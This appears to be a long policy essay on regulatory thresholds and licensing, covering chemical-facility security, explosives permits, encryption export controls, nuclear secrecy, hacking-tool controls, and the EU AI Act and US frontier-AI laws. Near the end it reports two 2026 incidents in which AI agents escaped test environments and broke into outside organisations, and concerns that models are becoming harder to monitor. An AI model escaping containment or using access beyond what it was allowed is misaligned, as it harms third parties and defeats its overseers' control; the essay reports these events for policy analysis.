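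Matching records works when another authority has records of the holder, and a government could look for unreported AI training in a similar way. Matching produces many false leads, as the Texas letters did, so officials need time to check them.

DHS rarely punished anyone. Between the 2015 fiscal year and August 2018, it imposed final penalties totaling less than $39,000 on four facilities, in five orders. Only two of the orders concerned a failure to file a Top-Screen. A hypothetical company might have to spend $50,000 a year on security if it reported, and face a 1-in-10 chance each year of being caught and fined $8,000 if it didn't. Not reporting would cost it an average of $800 a year in fines. The fine would have to exceed $500,000 before reporting became cheaper.

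DHS officials said that helping facilities comply was more productive than fining them. This works well for owners who did not know the rule, since the threat of a large fine for lateness would discourage them from coming forward. But it gives owners who know the rule and expect to stay hidden no reason to report. A regulator could distinguish the two groups by forgiving late reports and penalising holders who ignore a letter sent directly to them.

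### Exempt sites and split stocks

Some holders of hazardous chemicals did not have to report them under CFATS. Congress exempted all public water systems and wastewater plants, along with sites under certain other regulators. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2020) found at least 1,600 water and wastewater facilities with hazardous chemicals above a federal threshold. Other laws held these sites to requirements similar to more than half of the CFATS standards, but did not require employee background checks. Congress based the exemption on the type of owner, although a tank of chlorine is equally dangerous at a waterworks or a factory.

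Farms had a different kind of exemption. In January 2008 DHS postponed their reporting deadline "until further notice", and it never issued that notice. This spared many farmers from reporting fertiliser that they would soon spread on their fields. However, the most notorious American ammonium nitrate bomb, which killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, used fertiliser bought by someone posing as an ordinary farm customer. Terry Nichols bought 2,000 pounds from a Kansas farm cooperative under a false name, and came back less than three weeks later for another 2,000.

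A threshold also gives holders a reason to divide their stock, and whether dividing it avoids the rule depends on which quantities the rule adds together. CFATS counted the total on a site, while the EPA's accident rule counts each process separately, meaning each tank or group of connected tanks. A plant with three unconnected tanks holding 9,000 pounds of ammonia each, far enough apart that an accident at one would not affect the others, has 27,000 pounds in total. That total was well above the CFATS threshold of 10,000 pounds, but each tank is below the EPA's threshold, which is also 10,000 pounds.

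Under CFATS, a facility had to report if it held at least 60,000 pounds of propane, but it could leave out propane in tanks of 10,000 pounds or less (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). A site with 70,000 pounds therefore had to report if the propane was in one tank, but not if it was in seven 10,000-pound tanks. An emergency-planning rule, *40 CFR Part 355* of the Code of Federal Regulations, avoids this gap by requiring a facility to add up all it has of a substance, regardless of the number of containers or their location on the site.

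Even that rule counts only the stock at a single site. A dealer with 6,000 pounds of bagged fertiliser could keep 1,500 pounds at each of four addresses and report none of it to DHS. If the regulator is worried about accidental explosions, splitting the stock among four distant sites helps, because it makes the worst accident smaller. But it hardly changes the danger of theft or misuse by the owner, because one person can collect all four lots. A threshold aimed at misuse should therefore apply to the total amount one person controls, wherever they keep it.

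### Licences for individuals

Most of the CFATS thresholds were too high to affect someone who wanted enough material for one small bomb. The United States and the United Kingdom both license individuals for this reason. American law covers finished explosives, such as dynamite and detonators, while British law also covers the ingredients used to make them.

Before 2003, an American could buy explosives from a dealer in their own state by showing identification and filling in a form. The Safe Explosives Act of 2002 required every buyer to get a federal licence or permit from ATF. The applicant and any employees who will handle explosives must pass a background check, which excludes people with serious criminal convictions, among others. ATF must also verify that the applicant has somewhere safe to store the explosives. An ordinary user permit lasts three years. A cheaper limited permit lasts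 one year and allows up to six purchases in the holder's own state. The limit applies to the number of purchases rather than the amount bought, so a buyer who splits an order uses up the allowance faster.

In Great Britain, members of the public need a Home Office licence under the Poisons Act 1972 to import, acquire, possess or use certain poisons and explosives precursors (chemicals that someone could turn into explosives). The requirement dates from 2015, and Northern Ireland has its own scheme. Many precursors have household uses, so the law sets the threshold by strength. For example, people need a licence for hydrogen peroxide above 12 per cent or nitric acid above 3 per cent. The rule applies to any amount above that strength, so people can't avoid it by splitting a purchase into smaller ones, but they can still buy weaker products without a licence.

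| | United States | Great Britain |
|--|--|--|
| What needs a licence | Finished explosives | Strong precursors and listed poisons |
| Trigger | Receiving or transporting | Importing, acquiring, possessing or using |
| Must the applicant justify the need? | No | Yes |
| Main exemptions | Up to 50 pounds of black powder for antique guns; ammunition | Businesses and professional users |
| Maximum prison sentence | 10 years | 2 years |

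ATF must issue a permit to anyone who meets the conditions in the statute. The Home Office considers whether the applicant has a good reason to hold the chemical, whether a safer product would do, and whether the applicant is fit to hold it. British officials can therefore refuse a hobbyist with a clean record. This makes the British system stricter, but gives officials more room to be arbitrary.

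The American trigger leaves out people who make explosives for personal use, because federal law requires a manufacturing licence only for businesses. Shops can therefore sell exploding targets for rifle practice as two ingredients that legally become an explosive only when the customer mixes them. The British exemption for businesses has a similar weakness, since a buyer can falsely claim to run a business.

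Both schemes put a duty on the seller as well as the buyer. A British shop must see the licence and photo identification before each sale, and must report suspicious customers. A buyer who wants to avoid the law therefore has to deceive a seller or find a dishonest one, whereas a facility could avoid CFATS by not reporting. Congress tried to close this gap for ammonium nitrate in 2007 by ordering DHS to register both buyers and sellers. DHS proposed rules in 2011 but had not finished them when CFATS ended.

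### The lapse of July 2023

The American permit law has no expiry date, but Congress had to renew CFATS every few years. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). An objection blocked the bill in the Senate on 26 July. The Senate then left for its summer recess, and the programme's authority expired.

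About 3,300 high-risk facilities were no longer subject to the rules, according to an official statement in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023). As CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* explains, the agency could no longer require reports, carry out CFATS inspections or make facilities follow their security plans. It also stopped checking employees against the government's terrorist watchlist. Facilities can still ask for advice through the voluntary ChemLock programme.

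The main evidence of the lapse's effect is the agency's own estimates. Four months after the lapse, Kelly Murray, who ran the agency's chemical security work, estimated in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023) that at least 200 more facilities had probably acquired dangerous chemicals and about 36,000 people had gained or sought access to them without a check. Before the lapse, inspectors had been making 160 visits a month and finding a security gap in more than a third of them, so Murray estimated that hundreds of gaps had probably gone unnoticed. HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, an article written from inside the agency, gives 180 facilities and 41,000 people instead.

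All these figures extrapolate earlier rates to a period when nobody was collecting data. They describe missed checks, and Murray does not name any theft or attack that resulted. She argues that CISA would probably have identified a known or suspected terrorist during those four months, but her numbers only weakly support this. The checks began around the end of 2015 and had identified a little over ten people with possible terrorist ties. Ten in seven and a half years is about 0.4 every four months, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance of finding at least one. The chance would be higher if most of the checks took place in later years.

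The programme's benefit was hard to prove even while it was running. The agency calculated that it had improved security at high-risk facilities by nearly 60 per cent, but GAO found in 2018 that the agency's method measured the changes facilities had made and not how much those changes had reduced their vulnerability. Attacks on American chemical plants were also very rare before 2007, so a few years without an attack, with or without CFATS, are little evidence of whether the programme worked.

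Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who raised the objection, argued that such regulations favour big businesses by making it harder for new companies to enter the market, according to the Press Herald. This is plausible, since a fence and a security consultant cost a small firm a larger share of its income. Congress had tried to help smaller firms in 2014 with a faster route based on a fixed set of measures, but only 18 of 3,152 eligible facilities had used it by June 2018. DHS thought that most had already submitted ordinary plans and that some found the fixed measures too rigid, so the low uptake does not settle whether Paul was right.

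Congress had still not revived the programme in 2026. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* attributes this largely to one senator.

An expiry date, or sunset clause, forces legislators to reconsider a rule that may have become wasteful. It also allowed CFATS, a programme with almost unanimous support in the House, to end because the Senate ran out of time. Congress handled nuclear insurance more carefully. When the authority behind the Price-Anderson Act lapsed in the early 2000s, reactors that were already licensed remained covered, and only new ones would have lacked coverage.

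A similar clause for chemicals could have kept existing security plans in force while Congress argued about new ones. Congress could also have made the duty to report permanent and let only the more expensive duties expire. The Top-Screen cost facilities far less than the security measures, and it supplied the information legislators would need to decide whether to keep the other duties. If Congress revives CFATS, officials will have to start with a list of holders that facilities have not had to update since July 2023.

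## Encryption and weapons designs: licensing software and information

The United States has tried to license encryption software, information about nuclear weapons and tools for breaking into computers, even though people can copy all of these as easily as model weights. Unlike a company that sells its ammonium nitrate, someone who sends a friend a computer program still has the original. These licences also raise the question of whether the government is licensing speech, which licences for plutonium do not.

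### Encryption by key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and a key of n bits has 2^n possible values. An attacker who knows the encryption method can try them all. The times below assume a machine that tries 90 billion keys a second, about as fast as one that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built in 1998.

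| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|--|--|--|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^20 years |

Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and costs the user almost nothing.

Until the end of 1996 the State Department classed encryption as a munition. Americans could use keys of any length at home but needed a licence to export the software. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling on the controls, quotes an official's explanation that if encryption spread, foreign intelligence targets could more easily hide their communications. In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Key length thus became a proxy for whether American intelligence agencies could read the traffic. Netscape offered a 128-bit version of its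 market-leading web browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a system that keeps a spare key for investigators with a court order. In July 1998 the EFF's machine, which cost less than $250,000, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of that year. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

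The threshold failed partly because computers kept getting faster. Soon a student or a thief could also break the short keys that American intelligence could break in 1992, so the rule left foreign customers exposed to many other attackers.

### What the encryption controls delayed

The controls applied only to exports from the United States, but other countries also had mathematicians who could design encryption. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. American companies complained that they were losing sales, and online shopping needed strong encryption both in the United States and abroad.

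The rules were also easy to get around. The Commerce Department exempted printed source code (the text of a program as people write it), but required a licence for the same text on a floppy disk. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a free program for encrypting email, printed its source code as a set of books, carried them abroad and scanned them to recreate the program.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein found another gap in the rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn data into a short code that is hard to reverse. As a doctoral student, he wrote Snuffle, a program less than four printed pages long, to show that anyone could build encryption around such a function. A list of dangerous software will often omit a harmless-looking part that a competent person can use to rebuild what the list forbids.

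Defenders of the controls argued that they delayed the spread of strong encryption, even if they could not prevent it. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, accepted in 1996 that export controls had slowed the spread, though it recommended loosening them. The claim is plausible because most people use whatever protection their software comes with. Weak defaults could have kept much ordinary foreign traffic readable for years, even though a foreign army or a careful terrorist could download something better. The amount of intelligence this produced remains secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the harm the controls did. Some of that harm persisted until at least 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the short export keys of the 1990s, which old software still supported.

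Delaying careless users is somewhat useful to an agency that reads millions of messages. It is much less useful when one determined person could use the capability to cause a catastrophe, because that person would make the effort to find a copy.

American export rules on encryption began as a licensing requirement and now mostly require registration and notification. They still cover encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, but most companies rely on a licence exception that requires a yearly report or a short review. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify the government only if the encryption is non-standard. Some sales still need a licence, such as sales of certain network equipment to foreign governments.

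### Bernstein and Junger

Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, which he had described in a paper, in source code and in English instructions. Officials said he needed one for all three, and exempted the paper only after he sued. Courts almost never reviewed such decisions. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), a legal commentary, explained that almost the only way an exporter could get a review was to claim that the government had violated a constitutional right.

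In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Judge Betty Fletcher replied that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that a practical function does not cancel the protection of the First Amendment. She then found three faults in the licence:

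- Officials could refuse it whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", which was hardly a limit at all.
- They had 90 days to decide, but could refer a case to the President, who had no deadline.
- A disappointed applicant could not appeal to a court.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use code to discuss ideas, but thought that nearly everyone else just wants to keep messages secret. He quoted a ruling against Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to publish encryption programs he had written. The trial judge had found that people export encryption code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas".

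The lawsuits put pressure on the government, but neither side won a lasting victory, and no final judgment forced the government to abandon the controls. The Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the suit in 2003. Junger won his appeal in April 2000, when the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but the court added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

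### Secret from the moment of creation

Physicists, not officials, began nuclear secrecy. In April 1940 American scientists agreed to stop publishing work that might help Germany build a bomb. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) reports that a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that leading physicists' names had disappeared from the journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

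After the war, the first draft of the Atomic Energy Act favoured free publication of basic science. Senators tightened it in early 1946, after revelations of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada. They created a category called Restricted Data, which now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The data stays restricted until the government declassifies it.

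Lawyers call this "born classified" because the information is classified without an official having to examine or stamp a document. Someone who works out a bomb design at home, without ever seeing a government file, has created Restricted Data. Under ordinary secrecy rules, by contrast, President Carter's 1978 order generally stopped officials from classifying private research that used no government secrets, unless the government acquired a stake in it.

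The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. It also lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens. An author who wants to publish without legal risk must therefore get officials to clear the text, and that clearance amounts to a licence.

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the facts in an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had used only public information. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

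In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted an injunction in March. He doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, since that takes a large industry, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He also found that Morland had put together ideas that nobody had published in that form. Warren based his decision on the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly letting the magazine publish could lead to thermonuclear war, while wrongly stopping it would seriously infringe press freedom but could be corrected by a later court.

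Warren compared the two possible errors without estimating how likely either was, and advocates of AI licensing often reason in the same way. The argument is incomplete because the value of an injunction is the harm multiplied by how much the injunction reduces its probability. If other people can work out the same facts and print them, that reduction may be close to zero, however terrible the harm.

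A Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter describing the design, and the government gave up its case. Morland's article appeared in November 1979, according to MTSU's encyclopaedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The injunction had delayed it by about seven months, and readers could tell from the lawsuit that the government took its contents seriously. Under a settlement in September 1980, the court released about 95 per cent of the secret case documents, and the government agreed not to prosecute anyone. The magazine was left with a legal bill of about $250,000. The press lawyer Floyd Abrams told the House Committee on Government Operations that published material cannot be "rebottled as a secret".

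The leak did less damage to nuclear control than a leak of model weights might do to AI control, because readers of the article still needed plutonium to build a weapon. Secrecy about designs supplements the licensing of materials. Encryption software required no scarce material or equipment, since any home computer could run it. Model weights fall in between, because a large model needs expensive chips to run, but far fewer than its developer used to train it, and a user can rent them by the hour.

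Rules on information can also last for decades without being tested in court. Defence agencies requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders on patent applications in the 40 years to 1980, and the committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. In April 1978 an official imposed one on George Davida, a professor who had invented an encryption device. Inventors under such an order cannot disclose what they invented, which makes it hard to rally public support.

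### Tools for breaking into computers

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, added controls on hacking tools. It defined "intrusion software" roughly as software that evades or defeats a computer's defences to take data or run outside commands. The new controls covered the systems that deliver and direct intrusion software, such as those that companies sell to police and spies, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

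The definition also covered the work of people who defend computers, since researchers often write a program that exploits a flaw to prove that the flaw is real. Criminals would have ignored the rule that the Commerce Department drafted in May 2015, but a researcher could have needed a licence to explain such a program to a foreign software company, even the one that had to fix the flaw.

The department received almost 300 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the text of the eventual rule. Many warned that the draft covered far more than intended and could cripple legitimate research. The government went back to the other Wassenaar members rather than revise the draft, and in December 2017 they agreed to aim the controls more precisely at "command and control" tools. They also exempted ordinary software updates and technology that people exchange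 to report a flaw or respond to an attack.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021) announced the American version in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. A licence exception covers most sales, so the duty to apply depends largely on the buyer and the purpose:

| Who receives the tool | Does the exporter need a licence? |
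|--|--|
| A private company in Germany | No |
| A private company in China | Yes, unless it is a favoured user, such as a bank, or the purpose is to report a flaw or respond to an attack |
| A government agency in China | Yes |
| Anyone in Iran | Yes |
| Anyone, if the exporter has reason to know that they will break into systems without permission | Yes |

This is a better rule than the 2015 draft because it separates defenders from attackers by facts that an exporter can check. It took eight years from the first agreement. It exempts software that its author makes public, which protects researchers who share their work. But in a rule on AI, the same exemption would leave open-weight models uncontrolled while controlling models that a developer can still switch off.

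A licence also depends on the aims of the government that grants it. Israel's defence ministry approved exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, which several governments used against journalists and dissidents.

### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop expression before it happens rather than penalising it afterwards, as a libel judgment does. Requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, so a court would first ask whether an AI developer expresses anything by releasing a model.

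In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms developers use to train and run models, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect a model's weights, because nobody debates these numbers one by one and they instruct a machine rather than a person. They compare weights to object code, the binary version of a program that a computer runs, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to treat as speech.

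In a footnote, the *Bernstein* court said that it would "express no opinion" on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any. The comparison may still be right, but the decision does not support it. In 2001, another appeals court held that code can be both functional and expressive, in a case about a program that unlocked DVDs. It upheld an order against distributing the program because the law was aimed at what the program did.

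There is a reasonable argument on the other side, because researchers publish weights partly so that others can examine a model and test claims about it. Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle for similar reasons. A court might protect a university group that releases a small model with a paper, and give less protection to a company that releases a large one mainly for people to use.

Whether the text a model writes is protected speech is a separate question. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it as the user's speech, but not as the model's. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh points out that the Supreme Court has protected foreign propaganda for the sake of American readers, so the text may be protected even if the model has no rights. Peter Salib, another legal scholar, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager's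 suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

### Which AI licences could survive

If a court finds that a licence restricts speech, whether the licence survives depends heavily on its form. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, which forbids publication outright, from an administrative one, which makes people apply for permission first. To justify a classic restraint on grounds of national security, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. An administrative restraint can survive if it sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, gives applicants access to a court and makes the government justify a refusal. The table applies this analysis to four possible licences. The first row relies on Mark and Scher's view that hardware falls outside the First Amendment.

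| What needs permission | Likely treatment | Main legal weakness |
|--|--|--|
| Using large numbers of chips to train a model | Mostly conduct | Developers may say that it restricts their algorithms |
| Selling access to a model | Administrative restraint, if outputs are speech | Tests may judge what the model writes |
| Publishing weights | Administrative restraint, if weights are speech | Vague standards or slow decisions |
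| Publishing AI research | Classic restraint | The government must prove grave and immediate damage |

A licence for training is therefore the safest from legal challenge, and it also applies before there are any weights to copy. Secrecy rules for research are the most vulnerable, because only one judge has squarely upheld born-classified secrecy against a publisher, and his injunction ended before a higher court could review it.

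Legislators could not safely copy nuclear law's "common defense and security" test for a law on publishing model weights, because the test is no more precise than the standard that failed in *Bernstein*. That vagueness causes little trouble for plutonium, since owning it is not speech. A law on publishing weights would be legally safer if it named the capabilities that justify refusal, set a deadline that officials could not extend, and let developers appeal quickly. The same problems could arise under export law, which the government used for AI models in June 2026.

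Rules that require tests of dangerous capabilities may also be harder to defend in court, because the tests examine the content of a model's answers, such as whether it will explain how to make a pathogen. Courts uphold a content-based rule, one that depends on what someone says, only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral rule needs only a substantial connection to an important interest. Mark and Scher reply that the purpose of the tests is to prevent dangerous conduct, but they accept that a court might apply the stricter standard. Critics add that training a model to pass such tests can change what it says on other subjects.

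They think a licence could meet even the stricter standard, and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court there let the government ban training for designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful negotiation, without proof that an attack was imminent. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the ban covered only help coordinated with those groups, and someone who posts weights online has not coordinated with any terrorist. The Supreme Court's January 2025 decision on TikTok may be a more helpful precedent. The Court assumed that a forced sale of the app affected speech and still upheld it on national security grounds, under the more lenient standard.

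The burden of proof is harder to settle by careful drafting. A licence normally puts that burden on the applicant, but if publishing weights is speech, the government may have to show that a model is dangerous. A statute could require developers to run specified tests and hand over the results, and require the agency to prove from them that the model exceeded a defined threshold. That would block models that clearly failed, but when the tests were inconclusive, the agency would have to grant the licence, and nobody could recall the published weights if a later test showed that the model was dangerous.

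## AI laws in force that attach duties to capable models

The main AI laws in the European Union and the American states impose duties on companies that build sufficiently powerful models, whether or not the models have hurt anyone. These laws do not require a licence, so courts may not have to decide soon whether an AI licence restricts speech. The most detailed is the EU's AI Act of 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws.

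### How a model comes under the EU rules

The EU's AI Act places its strictest model rules on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if suitable tests show that it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It also qualifies if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

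A developer may not know how its model compares with its rivals' latest ones, so the Act adds training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, describes this as an initial figure that should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Commission can change it without a new Act, much as the NRC can add materials to its list.

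Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. A training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP on chips that together perform 10^19 operations a second would take about 46 days and pass the threshold on the twelfth. But the two weeks start when the developer knows that the run will pass the threshold, which may be before training starts, so the duty can begin before the dangerous capability exists.

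The developer can argue in its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category. The developer bears the burden of proof, as a licence applicant does, but the procedure doesn't require it to stop training while the Commission considers the arguments.

Below 10^25 FLOP there is no presumption, and the Commission has to justify designating a model. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

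- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The European Commission advises that autonomy or tool use can determine whether the rules cover a model behind AI agents. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be covered if it was unusually good at working alone. The last two criteria measure popularity rather than danger, though a flaw in a widely used model can affect more people. The rules would not cover a specialised biology tool, however dangerous, because it is not a general-purpose model.

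After six months, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider its model's designation, but only for new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category.

### What providers must do

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required these providers to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists all four duties.

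Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. It defines "without undue delay" by setting deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A company that signs must set out in advance how much risk it would accept and judge whether its model stays within that limit. It must send its assessment to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, by the time of release, but it does not have to wait for a reply.

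The duties fall on whoever develops a model and puts it on the market, not on someone who merely downloads a copy. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a person who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that compute. Possessing a capable model therefore triggers duties under the Act only for its maker, whereas the plutonium rules also cover other holders.

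### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the AI Office spent that year in "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which remain its preferred first step. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, access a model for testing and require a provider to reduce risks. The strongest measures are in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers its own remedy first, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

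A provider that refuses a request under Article 93 can be fined. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

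The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August.) More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and training data. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

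Two incidents that summer made the safety questions more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers on 11 September to "get their house in order" and said recalls were possible in extreme cases.

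In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Each had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in an interview with dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

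*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In November, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations, fines and removals from the market. The Commission has begun to use its powers but has not yet shown that it will use the strongest ones.

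It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Office can enforce the AI Act. The office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks this is far too few for the risks. An unnamed EU official admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on American technology.

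### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Both companies' models escaped during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Commission cannot use the Act against the companies over these incidents. Benifei and three other members of the Parliament agree that there is a gap, and regret that the EU shelved separate rules on AI liability that might have helped fill it.

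The Commission rejects this. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Regnier gave cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse as examples.

The wording of the Act gives each side some support. The exemption covers testing before release and makes no exception for accidents. It does exclude tests "in real world conditions", but the Act defines these as tests of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its model to attack outsiders. But the Act also requires developers to notify the Commission while a model may still be in training, and to assess risks that arise from development. Those duties would make little sense if the Act did not apply at all before release.

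Even if the courts accept the Commission's position, the Act would protect people less during testing than after release. The Commission could not intervene until a model under test had escaped and affected the EU, so the Act would work much like a harm-triggered rule for those models.

### The American reporting duty that ended in 2025

The United States had a federal reporting duty before the EU rules took effect. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, how they protected it, who owned and possessed its weights, and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, so the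 order covered some of the specialised biology tools that the EU rules leave out.

A separate duty applied to hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and computing power. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent of its maximum. This was strictly a possession trigger, because it applied even if the owner never trained a powerful model.

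The order required registration rather than a licence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. It was even less secure than CFATS, which could lapse because Congress had to renew it. Congress had never voted for the reporting duty, so a later president could revoke it by order.

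### California, New York and Illinois

Two of the states kept the federal threshold. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended final version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, it applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

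Both states reserve most duties for "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares their rules with those of the EU.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|--|--|--|--|
| Trigger for the main duties | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | The same, with a link to New York |
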